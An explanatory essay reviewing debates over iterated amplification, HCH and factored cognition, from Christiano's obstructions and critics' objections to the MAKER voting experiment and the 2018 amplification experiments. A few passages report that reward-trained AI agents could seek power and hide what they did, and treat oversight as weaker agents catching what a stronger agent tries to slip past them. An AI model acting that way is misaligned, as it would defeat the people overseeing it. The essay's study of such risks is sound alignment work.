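If the amplification procedure lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, he can hear at most 86,400 bits. We can define the low part as every policy that someone could carry out knowing f only for sequences up to that length. When he helps amplify such a policy, his contribution depends only on the values of f for those sequences, so the amplified policy is also in the low part. Repeated amplification therefore never produces the value of f for a sequence of 86,401 bits, although he could have given it with one more second.

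The function has to be random for this to work. If f only computed whether the number of 1s was odd or even, two copies could each check half the sequence and a third could combine their answers. A random function has no such structure, so the problem can't be split into smaller questions for the copies to answer.

Whether the obstruction matters depends on what f contains. If f is just noise, any other noise would work as well. If it contains facts about what Christiano values, he thinks a system could manage without them for some time, since it could still know that people want to stay in control and avoid anything terrible. In the worst case, f contains something useful, such as a way of making accurate predictions. A rival system that had it and was built without amplification could then outperform the amplified one.

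Christiano's other case is less exact but more realistic. The people in the tree must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each has only one day and has never come across calculus. There may be no way to teach them the theory in that time. They would then have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly, though none of them understands it. Christiano thought this sounded hard, and he thought the most interesting possible obstruction was a concept slightly too complicated for any one member of the tree to understand.

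Christiano proved that the random function is an obstruction, but only in a model where one person holds information that nobody can divide. The textbook case involves an ordinary kind of knowledge, but nobody has proved that it is out of reach. Physicists did arrive at general relativity over generations, starting from people who knew no calculus, though each had years to learn what earlier ones had found.

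### Working with things nobody has read

Christiano's remedy was to let people handle material without reading it. In his scheme, a message can contain pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or agents. Whoever receives a pointer can open it or pass it on unopened.

Suppose someone has to find the smallest number in a list but can see only that the list consists of [green] followed by [purple]. They ask one helper for the smallest number in [purple] and get back another pointer, [black]. They ask a second helper which of [green] and [black] is smaller, and pass on the reply. They have done their part without seeing any number, and the helper who received [purple] can do the same with a slightly shorter list. Pointers also fill a gap in the addition example, where the person had to halve a list of a million numbers, too many for anyone to read in the time.

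Christiano added a large external memory, where agents can store material, give each other pointers to it and run programs on it. Ought notes that a tree with pointers is computationally universal. Each person could carry out one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so together they could run any program. This removes the limits of memory and message length. However, someone still has to supply the program, and anyone who had a program for writing good textbooks on relativity would not need the people.

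It is harder to say whether pointers can also replace understanding. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose two debaters agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't understand these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, because people may not be able to do this reliably, and a skilled debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

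A proof is the favourable case because its steps are valid whether or not the person checking them understands the terms. The textbook also requires someone to judge which example will help a student, or whether a strictly true sentence will mislead. Pointers also don't help with the random function if no copy may listen for longer than a day.

Christiano was nevertheless fairly optimistic. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The tree would contain 1,111,111,111 people, who would together do about three million years of work. cousin_it replied that a day was not enough even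 to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day in the tree would be like. Christiano did not answer there. The tree's size does not resolve this objection, because adding people does not change how much each person can learn in a day.

Trees this large also have to cope with mistakes. If each node goes wrong once in a million times, the tree for 20 variables will contain about two mistakes, and Christiano's tree for relativity about 1,100. Some will do no harm, but one near the top could spoil the answer. Each person might also act sensibly on what they see while the overall computation goes wrong, so Ought suggests giving people a command that turns the whole tree into something they can inspect. But inspecting a huge computation in fifteen-minute pieces is itself a hard problem to divide. Ought worries that inspection may only help the tree become good at this kind of reasoning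 if the tree is good at it already.

### How Christiano and others see the programme now

Christiano had doubts from the start, writing in 2016 that capability amplification looked less tractable than the other problems he had proposed and might turn out to restate the original problem of building an AI that does the right thing. Two years later, experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed only that the training process could work on small artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H.

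By 2023, Christiano no longer expected amplification to scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He wrote this in the comments on *linkpost introducing superalignment*, a forum post about OpenAI's plans for aligning very capable AI, and said the same of debate. He thought a large part of the obstacle was obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that nobody can locate, but he saw little sign yet that this would be a practical problem for systems modestly better than people. He also thought dividing tasks was a core and increasingly important part of how all the big AI companies approached alignment.

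Jan Leike, who was working on those plans at OpenAI, replied in the same discussion that there had never been good reason to expect such methods to scale indefinitely. He wanted them to do much of the work of aligning AI researchers of roughly human ability, who could then help with the rest. Christiano pointed out in a comment that Leike's approach depends on whether a team of weaker agents can catch what a stronger agent is trying to get past them, not on whether HCH is good. Many researchers who divide tasks today may therefore not need Christiano's induction, because they are not trying to approximate HCH.

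Researchers still disagree about how much the approach can achieve. In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known critics. In gustaf's record of the debate (2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky suggests that current human institutions cannot align superintelligent AI, and Irving signals strong disagreement.

Christiano has become more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" and puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He notes that companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. This training is very different from having a model learn its goals by imitating a person and their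 helpers. Patel (2026), who interviewed Christiano in November, reports in *Paul Christiano* that he thinks better graders, the systems that score a model's work, will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

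## The case that combining weak agents assumes the ability it is meant to produce

Yudkowsky published his objections to amplification in 2018, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. He doubted that agents who each understand very little could together understand something difficult, unless the understanding came from somewhere else. Later critics with related doubts disagree about whether amplification gets its ability from the people in the tree, from whoever organises them, or never gets it.

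### An algorithm nobody has time to learn

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something Christiano's method could not do. In reply, Yudkowsky imagines copies of one clever agent, each of which works for one day and then stops. Each copy knows arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation. That technique trains a neural network using information about how the slope of its error changes as its weights change, without writing out the full table of those changes.

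For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries. The method needs only how the slopes change in one direction at a time, which it can estimate by comparing the slopes at two nearby points. To think of this, someone would have to understand what the table was for well enough to see that they never needed to write it down.

Yudkowsky admitted that the method was already out of date, but he chose it because it has no obvious everyday counterpart. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought anyone who found a comparison for this method would probably have to understand calculus already. The copies are in much the same position as the people in Christiano's example, who have to write a textbook on relativity.

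Yudkowsky saw one way for the copies to succeed. As Ought pointed out, people who pass pointers to one another can run any computer program between them. The copies could therefore run the program of an AI that could invent the algorithm, without understanding what it did. But somebody would have to supply that program first, as with the relativity textbook. Yudkowsky called such an arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's argument about a person who follows rules for Chinese symbols. Unlike Searle, he thinks the whole room could understand Chinese even if the person inside does not. For the same reason, he doubts that the good intentions of the people inside would carry over to the whole.

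There is some middle ground between understanding calculus fully and running a program blindly. One copy could spend its day improving an explanation of slopes, and a later copy could start from that explanation instead of working everything out. School pupils learn calculus from books in this way, although it took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century to invent it. But pupils have months, while in Yudkowsky's example some copy has to learn enough to have the idea, and then have it, in one day. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

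Christiano did not describe how the copies would do it. He suggested an experiment on a different task, because inventing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He expected amplification to manage things that seemed harder to him, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as hard. He thought they disagreed about how far people can divide cognitive work, and he hoped to find and test simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Such tests would be useful, but a simple task may need only ideas that fit into a day, in which case success on it would not answer Yudkowsky's example.

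### What the person could have worked out anyway

Christiano modeled amplification on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. In its later versions, a network suggests promising moves, and a search follows them many moves ahead and finds better ones. The network then trains on what the search found, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

Yudkowsky agreed that this works, but he credited the rules of Go, which determine who has won. He described a different network that is never given the result of a game but chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Someone could train a second network to produce immediately what the first produces after 100 rounds, run it further from there, and train again on the result. Each version would reach a given level of play faster than the last. But if the original network would stop improving at some level however long it ran, the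 later versions would stop at that level too. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the starting agent could have become very smart by itself, given enough time.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. By his account, the ability is already in the people, at least as something they could develop. In the earlier example of adding up a long list, someone who can add two numbers could add up a million of them alone in a few months, so amplification only makes the job faster.

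The remaining dispute is whether work split into one-day pieces can achieve what a person could in a very long life. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would be much less of a problem. But as he understood the plan, each agent would be less able than an average person and live for only a day, and he wasn't sure such a system would ever invent the wheel. He still urged donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use.

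### The step that nobody divides

In the series that begins with *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) notes that each scheme for dividing work leaves one step undivided. He explains in *Intuition*, a later post, that this step is judging the final statement in debate and solving a problem using the helpers' answers in HCH. In both cases, a single person does the step in their head.

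Christiano could agree, since he never meant to replace the person. But Harth thinks the undivided step includes most of the difficult work, because the person also has to decide what to ask. He invites readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and write down every thought. Most people can't do it in one step, so they work out 10 times 17, then 2 times 17, and add 170 and 34 to get 204. But choosing to start with 10 times 17 was also a single step, and nobody can observe how their own mind did it.

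A person in the tree could ask a helper how to divide the problem, but Harth doubts that the helper would do much better. Good questions usually come from what someone has already understood. A chess player may study several lines before she realises that they all depend on one bishop, and only then can she ask what to do about it. Harth models this by supposing that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what they understand already. If they start at 1, then after t questions they have reached

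(1 + c)ᵗ

A made-up example shows why this is a problem for HCH. Suppose Ann has an hour and excellent helpers. She can ask 50 questions, and each answer increases her understanding by 10%, so it grows from 1 to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Beth has a hundred years but no helpers. She answers each question herself in a few seconds and gains only a thousandth as much from it, but she answers a million of them, so her understanding reaches 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. Any problem that needs an understanding of 1,000 is beyond Ann, even if every helper's answer is perfect, so the model contains what Christiano calls an obstruction.

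But if Ann could pass on everything she had understood, the next person would start at 117 instead of 1. After 21 people in a row, they would be ahead of Beth. One reader told Harth that he would count this as dividing the problem, just inefficiently. So the model's pessimistic result depends on how much Ann can convey in writing. If only a hundredth of her understanding got through, the next person would finish 17% ahead of her. Harth expects the losses to be serious, partly because a helper may not know which of their findings matter to someone else. He believes one of the main ideas in his own series began as a footnote, and a helper with a different question to answer might have left it out.

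Harth objects that the nodes must already be able to divide problems well and don't have time to get better at it. He is more hopeful about debate, which he describes as nearly the same as HCH with a perfect adviser on how to divide each question. Debate makes the judge's job easier, but it relies on debaters who are already very good at finding the right division.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was not convinced that HCH would fall short. Harth had set aside brute force, in which a tree tries every way of dividing the task. Shah pointed out that if every node has two helpers, 99 rounds of perfect distillation would approximate a tree of about 10³⁰ people. He did not expect the reasoning of that many people, or even a billion, to look anything like one person's, and he thought trying large numbers of possibilities would be much more practical. Trying many possibilities helps most when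 people can recognise a good answer once they have it, and when a trained model can stand in for so large a tree.

### Ramanujan and the numbered houses

Shah himself described an argument against factored cognition in a podcast remark that Harth quotes in *Intuition*. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could hear a very difficult problem and give the answer at once, and when people asked how, he could say little more than that it had come to him. If some problems need such flashes of insight, it is hard to see how anyone could divide them into easier questions.

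Alex Zhu retells a well-known story about Ramanujan in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave all the solutions, including those with n outside that range. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to mind.

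The algebra shows how much that reply skipped. The two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1) / 2

which is the same as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

So (2n + 1) divided by 2x must be very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for the square root of 2 gives better and better approximations: 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408, ... Every other one, starting with 3/2, describes a street. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

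A task tree can easily check this answer. One helper adds up the numbers from 1 to 203, another adds up those from 205 to 288, and both get 20,706. The tree can also find the answer without any insight, by giving each of 451 helpers one length of street and asking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square number. Only the helper with 288 will say yes. But Ramanujan found a rule for all such streets, and the tree couldn't find that as easily by trying every possible rule, because nobody has a list of them. Zhu similarly thinks reasoning in explicit steps is good enough for checking Ramanujan's claims, since mathematicians have verified most of them, but he sees no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions they came from.

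Harth answers that intuition is not a special way of thinking. People who catch a ball don't know how their brain worked out where it would land, and people who know that eight fives are forty don't observe themselves getting the answer. They call a result intuitive only when they can't explain it afterwards. Someone who feels sure that a theorem is true and finds a proof two minutes later will cite the proof from then on, even though it wasn't what convinced them.

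This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but Harth thinks it makes things worse for factored cognition, because all thinking then consists of steps whose workings are hidden. He calls these steps cognitive primitives. An experienced chess player, unlike a beginner, has one that gives an immediate impression of who is winning. People usually acquire such primitives over years of practice, but a helper has only an hour. HCH could start with an expert, but it would then have to rely mostly on the primitives the expert already had.

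On this view, the people in a task tree must already have the ability the tree is meant to produce. A neuroscientist might still divide a chess player's sense of a position into simpler brain processes, as Dennett would recommend. The people in the tree can't divide it that way, because they exchange questions and answers, and the player can't put those processes into words. So no tree of people may be able to produce, from simpler questions, a skill that philosophers could hope to explain by simpler parts.

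However, the tree may not have to reproduce the skill. It could check how many of Ramanujan's earlier claims had turned out to be true, and use that to determine how far to rely on the next one. It could then use his intuition without understanding it, but only if Ramanujan, or a machine with the same gift, was one of its nodes. A good record on claims that people can check also doesn't guarantee that the claims they can't check are right.

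### One exception is enough

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that people can divide many problems, as they do in assembly lines and in competitive markets where one firm's product can replace another's. But in 2022 he argued that this ability isn't enough for AI safety, because anyone who relies mainly on division to align AI has to divide that problem into subproblems, those into smaller ones, and so on. If there is even one that people can't divide without missing something crucial, the whole effort may fail.

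This condition is hard to meet. Suppose there are 100 subproblems, and people have a 99% chance of finding a good division for each, independently of the others. Their chance of dividing all 100 well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 subproblems, it is less than 1%. In practice, people can often get around a subproblem they can't divide, either by solving the larger problem differently or by letting one person work on the subproblem for a year. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest against a plan that allows neither workaround. It is weaker against Leike's more limited aim of aligning AI systems that do research about as well as humans, which may involve fewer subproblems.

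A reader objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that start-ups worth more than $100 million nearly always have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, so a group's success supports factored cognition only if nobody in it does more than a small part of the work. He also suspected that success leads companies to hire more people, noting that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

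After working in organisations that were trying to grow, Wentworth came to think that good ways of dividing a new problem are rare. Adding helpers doesn't always make them easier to find. For example, someone who can't tell a real expert from a fraud with a good reputation probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, so asking a helper to choose the expert only moves the difficulty to choosing the helper.

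Joe Collman defended HCH against this by suggesting that the person at the top should not divide a difficult question. They could pass it on whole to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches, criticise one another, and spend nearly all their effort catching mistakes. Wentworth answered that whenever he raised a problem, defenders said the people in the tree would deal with it. He argued that this implied a long unwritten list of things those people must be able to do, and he wanted to see it in advance. If they were supposed to get the list by asking their copies, he wanted to know where the copies would get it.

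Collman agreed that there was such a list of abilities. He said this was why the system included people, and that anyone who could write down the whole list would probably not need them. Relying on people is reasonable if they have the abilities on the list. Collman was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team would have them, given a couple of weeks and their own HCH to consult. Wentworth replied that watching HCH would not settle this, because an observer who doesn't know the right questions can't tell whether HCH has failed to ask one.

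### Whether copies of one person would do better

Much of Wentworth's evidence came from companies and bureaucracies. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, objected that their members want different things. A department may exaggerate its costs to get a bigger budget, and a manager may take credit for someone else's work. Economists assume such conflicts when they explain why firms exist or why markets waste resources, and Dai thought that removing the conflicts from their models would remove most of the waste. The copies of one person in HCH share aims, and their labour is free and unlimited, so HCH can devote far more work to coordination than any company can.

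Wentworth answered that shared aims don't tell people what to do. He had worked at start-ups with about 20 employees who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. In his view, much of the difficulty is assigning credit, or working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. If 50 honest helpers contribute to a wrong answer, they still have to find the mistake.

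Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. The charge saved them time because each person could see from it how much a risk would affect the others. It wasn't meant to stop cheating, since they trusted one another to report honestly.

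Dai replied that conflicting interests make such prices less accurate, and that a lot of detailed work need not be a problem when labour is free. He kept asking why shared aims and unlimited free labour would still not be enough. He said he was sceptical of HCH himself, but thought Wentworth had not justified his confidence. Wentworth answered, in part, that in a very large tree the most persuasive messages would reach the top whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well.

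Evidence from real organisations can't settle this. Wentworth's best examples of groups with shared aims had about 20 members, and he admitted that organisations struggle to get very big without letting in people who chase credit. Large organisations therefore nearly always have both problems, so it is hard to tell how well they would work with only one.

Shah pointed out another advantage of copies. A company has to train every new employee, but designers could work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if HCH depended on this advantage, its defenders should emphasise it more and test it on people soon. But much of the ability would then lie in the organisation. The copies could be as limited as before, and the tree would succeed because somebody had found them a good procedure to follow.

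### Helpers who have left the room

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks a task tree lacks the constant interruptions that happen in a single brain. He pictures the brain as many small processes, most of which do nothing at any moment. Each one has information about a particular situation and interrupts when it detects that situation.

Byrnes gives the example of a programmer who believes that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. This isn't quite true, but the programmer can rely on it because they remember other facts when an exception comes up. If the code contains a file location, they remember that the two systems write locations differently. If it opens a window on the screen, they remember a different problem. They don't have to go through a list of exceptions each time.

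Byrnes compares a helper in a task tree to someone who comes into a meeting, gives a report and leaves. If what they know becomes important later, they are no longer there to mention it. Someone who stays may sit quietly for half an hour, then speak up because they tried a colleague's suggestion last week and it failed.

Each helper may have this ability while they work, but the tree as a whole doesn't. He isn't claiming that anyone has hidden it in the nodes or in the organisation. Christiano's later versions of HCH partly supply it, because they let a person go back to the same helper and pass on a pointer to another one. But somebody still has to think of asking, and a person who doesn't know that file locations are a problem has no reason to go back to the helper who does.

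An unlimited tree could make up for this by using more helpers. If there were 10,000 known exceptions to rules about code, it could give each one to a different helper and have every helper check every line, which is ten million checks for a 1,000-line program. This would work for exceptions that somebody has already written down. It would help less with something like last week's failed idea, which mattered only because of a suggestion nobody had expected.

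Byrnes has seen the same difficulty at work. He agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps a great deal, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realises the customer needs something else. He thinks a project like this would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as long on it. If everyone had to talk to everyone else, each person would have to keep up with 99 colleagues instead of 9, in a tenth of the time.

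Byrnes called himself only cautiously pessimistic, and designers could change the tree to meet his objection, for example by keeping every helper available and sending each of them every new message so that any of them could interrupt. With 1,000 helpers, each message would have 1,000 readers, who would all need enough time to follow the whole discussion. They would no longer be doing the small, mostly independent pieces of work that factored cognition relies on.

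## Where the ability sits when a divided task succeeds

Much of the dispute about amplification concerns hypothetical trees of agents, where nobody can observe what each agent contributes. But teams of weak agents have also completed real tasks, and in those cases we can find out who divided the task, who wrote the instructions, what assigned each piece to an agent and what caught the mistakes.

### A million moves

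*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. It used separate calls to a small language model for each move. The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole pile to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way and then put them back on top, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

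Earlier in 2025, other researchers had found that leading language models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with more. Those models had to produce the whole list of moves. In MAKER, each call receives the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary code copies that position into the next prompt.

The prompt also contains the method. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With two disks, this rule moves the small disk to the second peg, the large disk to the third, and then the small disk onto the large one. The rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so a model call can follow it without working out the whole solution.

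Meyerson and colleagues therefore supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They did so to study "execution", or carrying out a plan, separately from "insight", or finding one. They note that language models most often suggest this strategy when nobody gives them one, so a model could probably have supplied it. They also accept that a programmer could write code to solve the puzzle. Such a program could replace every call to the model, much as logic gates replaced the clerks who multiplied 27 by 4.

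Following the rule still took some ability. Ryle had argued that someone who knows a general maxim must also be able to apply it to the case at hand, and in one of MAKER's calls the model failed to do this. At move 539,011, the top disks on the three pegs were 8, 1 and 3, and disk 2 lay directly under disk 1. The only legal move that left disk 1 alone was to put disk 3 on disk 8. The model wrongly counted disk 2 as free to move, so it found three "legal" moves instead of the one the rule implied. It then kept reconsidering the rule until it ran out of space, even though it had been given the correct rule.

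### What voting can add

For short answers, the model got about one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting through 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. MAKER therefore takes a vote on every move. It keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single call is right, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, then

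probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The formula comes from pairing each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k with the sequence in which every vote is swapped and the wrong answer wins by k. If a single call is right with probability p, the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the odds that the vote picks the right answer are the odds that a single call is right, raised to the power k.

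A model that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1 on each move. Requiring a lead of three votes raises those odds to 970,299 to 1, but there are more than a million moves, so the whole run would succeed only about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, the odds rise to about 96 million to 1, and the run would succeed 99% of the time. MAKER's model was right more than 99% of the time, so a lead of three was enough.

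Longer tasks need few extra votes. If a model is right 99% of the time, adding one vote to the required lead lets the system handle about 99 times as many moves at the same risk.

If the model is right only 40% of the time, its odds are 2 to 3, and voting makes them worse. Requiring a lead of four votes lowers the odds to 16 to 81, so the right answer wins about 16% of the time. With a lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time. If the model is right exactly 50% of the time, voting doesn't change its odds.

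These figures assume that all the wrong calls give the same answer. A model that is right 40% of the time can still do well if its mistakes differ from one another. If they were spread evenly over six wrong answers, each would get only 10% of the votes, and the right answer would win more than 97% of the time if a lead of four votes were required to win. Voting can greatly increase the right answer's advantage, but only if the model already gives that answer more often than any particular wrong one.

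Dividing the task into single moves also made the system far more reliable than any one call, because short answers make voting practical. Suppose each call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each one right 99% of the time. Only about one list in 23,000 would be completely correct, so the system would need an enormous number of calls before enough correct lists agreed. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a million-move run would cost about 17,000 times as much as with one move per call. We can use the formula to explain the extra reliability without crediting any call with more ability than it has.

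Meyerson and colleagues chose a model by measuring each candidate's error rate on a sample of moves and calculating what a full run would cost. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was far cheaper for the full run than the other proprietary models, saving thousands of dollars, although gpt-4.1-nano cost less per word and o3-mini made fewer mistakes. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, at 20 cents per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), but the service that ran it was less dependable. The run with gpt-4.1-mini took at least three calls to the model per move, or more than three million in all.

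### Mistakes that repeat

The voting formula also assumes that each call is an independent attempt. If a particular position tends to confuse the model in the same way every time, asking again may only repeat the mistake. If errors were independent and occurred in one call in a thousand, the first two votes would both be wrong on only about one move in the entire run. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

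Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the final system discarded any answer over 750 tokens, along with any in the wrong format. This hardly changed the average error rate, because few answers were that long, but it removed some of the cases where several calls went wrong together.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide, more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2, from the top of the third peg, onto disk 13. Several calls read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, concluded that its top disk was 14, and moved disk 13 there instead. When they wrote down the new position, some put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so calls that had made the same mistake split their votes between two candidates. The right answer won, but part of its lead came from that split.

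A single position like this could ruin the run. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on just one of the million moves, then with a required lead of three votes the run would succeed at most 23% of the time, even if the model got every other move right. A step that the nodes reliably get wrong is a problem similar to the one Wentworth worries about, a single subproblem that nobody can divide. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using a mixture of models, but they regard correlated errors as an open problem.

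Separate checkers can do things voting cannot. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse teams in which some agents produce parts of an answer and others test whether groups of parts fit together. Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which the third step wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). If a group of steps passes a test, every step in the group is sound. If the second and third steps fail a test together, and the team already knows the second is sound, the mistake must be in the third. The team can therefore find a mistake even when the agent responsible for that step has given no verdict.

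But the analysis assumes that a checker never approves something wrong, though it may fail to answer. That is reasonable for a program that verifies formal proofs but less so for software tests, which can all pass even when the code has a bug. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik leave such cases outside their theory. So the network can spread knowledge of which steps are sound, but that knowledge has to come from checkers that somebody had good reason to trust.

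### Letting the agents divide the task

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting a model choose how to divide a task. The task was to multiply large numbers, which language models of the time did poorly. One kind of agent proposed a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. To multiply 12,345 by 67,890, for example, an agent could propose multiplying 12,345 by 67,000 and by 890, then adding the two products. Other agents voted on which proposal to use. The two smaller problems then went through the same process, up to a fixed depth of five, after which a third kind of agent solved the pieces and a fourth voted on the combined answers.

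All four kinds of subagent were gpt-4.1-mini with different instructions. As the number of votes required rose, the system's accuracy reached 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on problems with two six-digit numbers. A single call did worse on both.

This is better evidence than the Hanoi run that weak nodes can organise their own work, because nobody told them where to split 67,890. Meyerson and colleagues still chose the general scheme, in which four kinds of agent take turns and a problem splits into two parts. Code can count votes on a Hanoi move by checking whether two answers are identical, but two good ways to split a multiplication may have nothing in common, so some agents had to judge which proposal was better. Harth had objected that task trees leave the choice of a division to an unexplained judgement inside a node. Here the designers assigned that judgement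 to separate nodes but did not explain it.

Long multiplication also very likely appeared many times in the model's training text, so the model may have needed only to recall and apply a method. A fairer test of whether agents can work out how to divide a task would use a problem that nobody had divided before.

Meyerson and colleagues point out that a division always exists in one sense, because everything a language model does is already a long series of simple operations on computer chips. They hope that most important problems can also be divided at a level between those operations and the whole task, into pieces that agents can still describe in words. That middle level may be missing for Harth's chess player, who cannot say how she sees who is winning.

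### The experiments of 2018

The first experiments on amplification left even less to the nodes. Christiano and colleagues trained networks on five artificial tasks and wrote a program to divide each question in place of a person. In one task, the network was given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after a certain number of shuffles. For 13 shuffles, the program would first query the network for the item's position after six, then for the position six shuffles after that. It would look up the last shuffle itself.

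The program could handle two or three shuffles without the network. As with the long list of numbers, each stage of training roughly doubled the number of shuffles the program and network could handle together, up to 63. The other tasks were finding the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, adding up a function over all the inputs that fit a pattern, finding which labelled group a point belonged to, and finding the length of the shortest route between two points.

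On all five tasks, the network learned nearly as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. A second network learned to imitate how the program divided questions and took over most of that work, so the program had to provide only between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations, depending on the task. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues concluded that learning how to divide a task can take far fewer examples than learning the task itself.

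The route-finding task is the most interesting of the five because the program did more than break a route into shorter ones. It prompted the network for a good first step towards the destination, then got a second suggestion by prompting it again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It checked that each suggestion was a neighbouring point and kept the one that the network rated as closer to the destination. The program did not need to be given any routes, only a way to distinguish a better step from a worse one. Repeated training turned many small improvements into an ability to find routes.

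The trained network answered each question directly, without dividing it, so the finished ability still does not sit in the program. Christiano and colleagues say the network might use a completely different method from the one used in training, which they consider an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. The program therefore explains how the network was trained but not how it works.

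Christiano and colleagues state that these experiments don't test whether people can divide interesting real tasks. In each experiment, someone already knew a division that worked.

### Putting the ability in the instructions

An AI safety team could try to write down how to divide every question. It might make a table of 100 million questions, chosen to cover every kind of human reasoning, and write next to each one the subquestions to ask and a short piece of code that combines the answers. HCH would then need no people, because each node would find its question in the table, send off the subquestions and run the code.

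If each step were looked up, Christiano's tree would no longer need a person, since looking something up takes no intelligence. But the team that wrote the entries would have had to work out in advance how to reason about everything. Block's table of conversations is similar, because its intelligence also came from the people who wrote it.

Block's table had to contain every reply, whereas this team would write only ways to divide questions, which the tree could combine in ways nobody had considered. For example, the clerk with 200 rows of digits could add two numbers that no one had ever added before. The team would therefore have to foresee every kind of step, but not every question. It is easy to show that the 200 rows cover every case of addition. Nobody knows how to show this for reasoning in general, and the tree could not proceed with a question that the table did not cover.

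A more practical version replaces the table with a manual and a person who has studied it. No one could list every ten-word English sentence with its German translation, but people can learn to translate any of them. Likewise, someone trained on the manual could divide questions it doesn't contain. They would also understand a misspelled question, which might not match any row of the table. The manual works only because its reader has these abilities, so part of the intelligence has moved back into the node.

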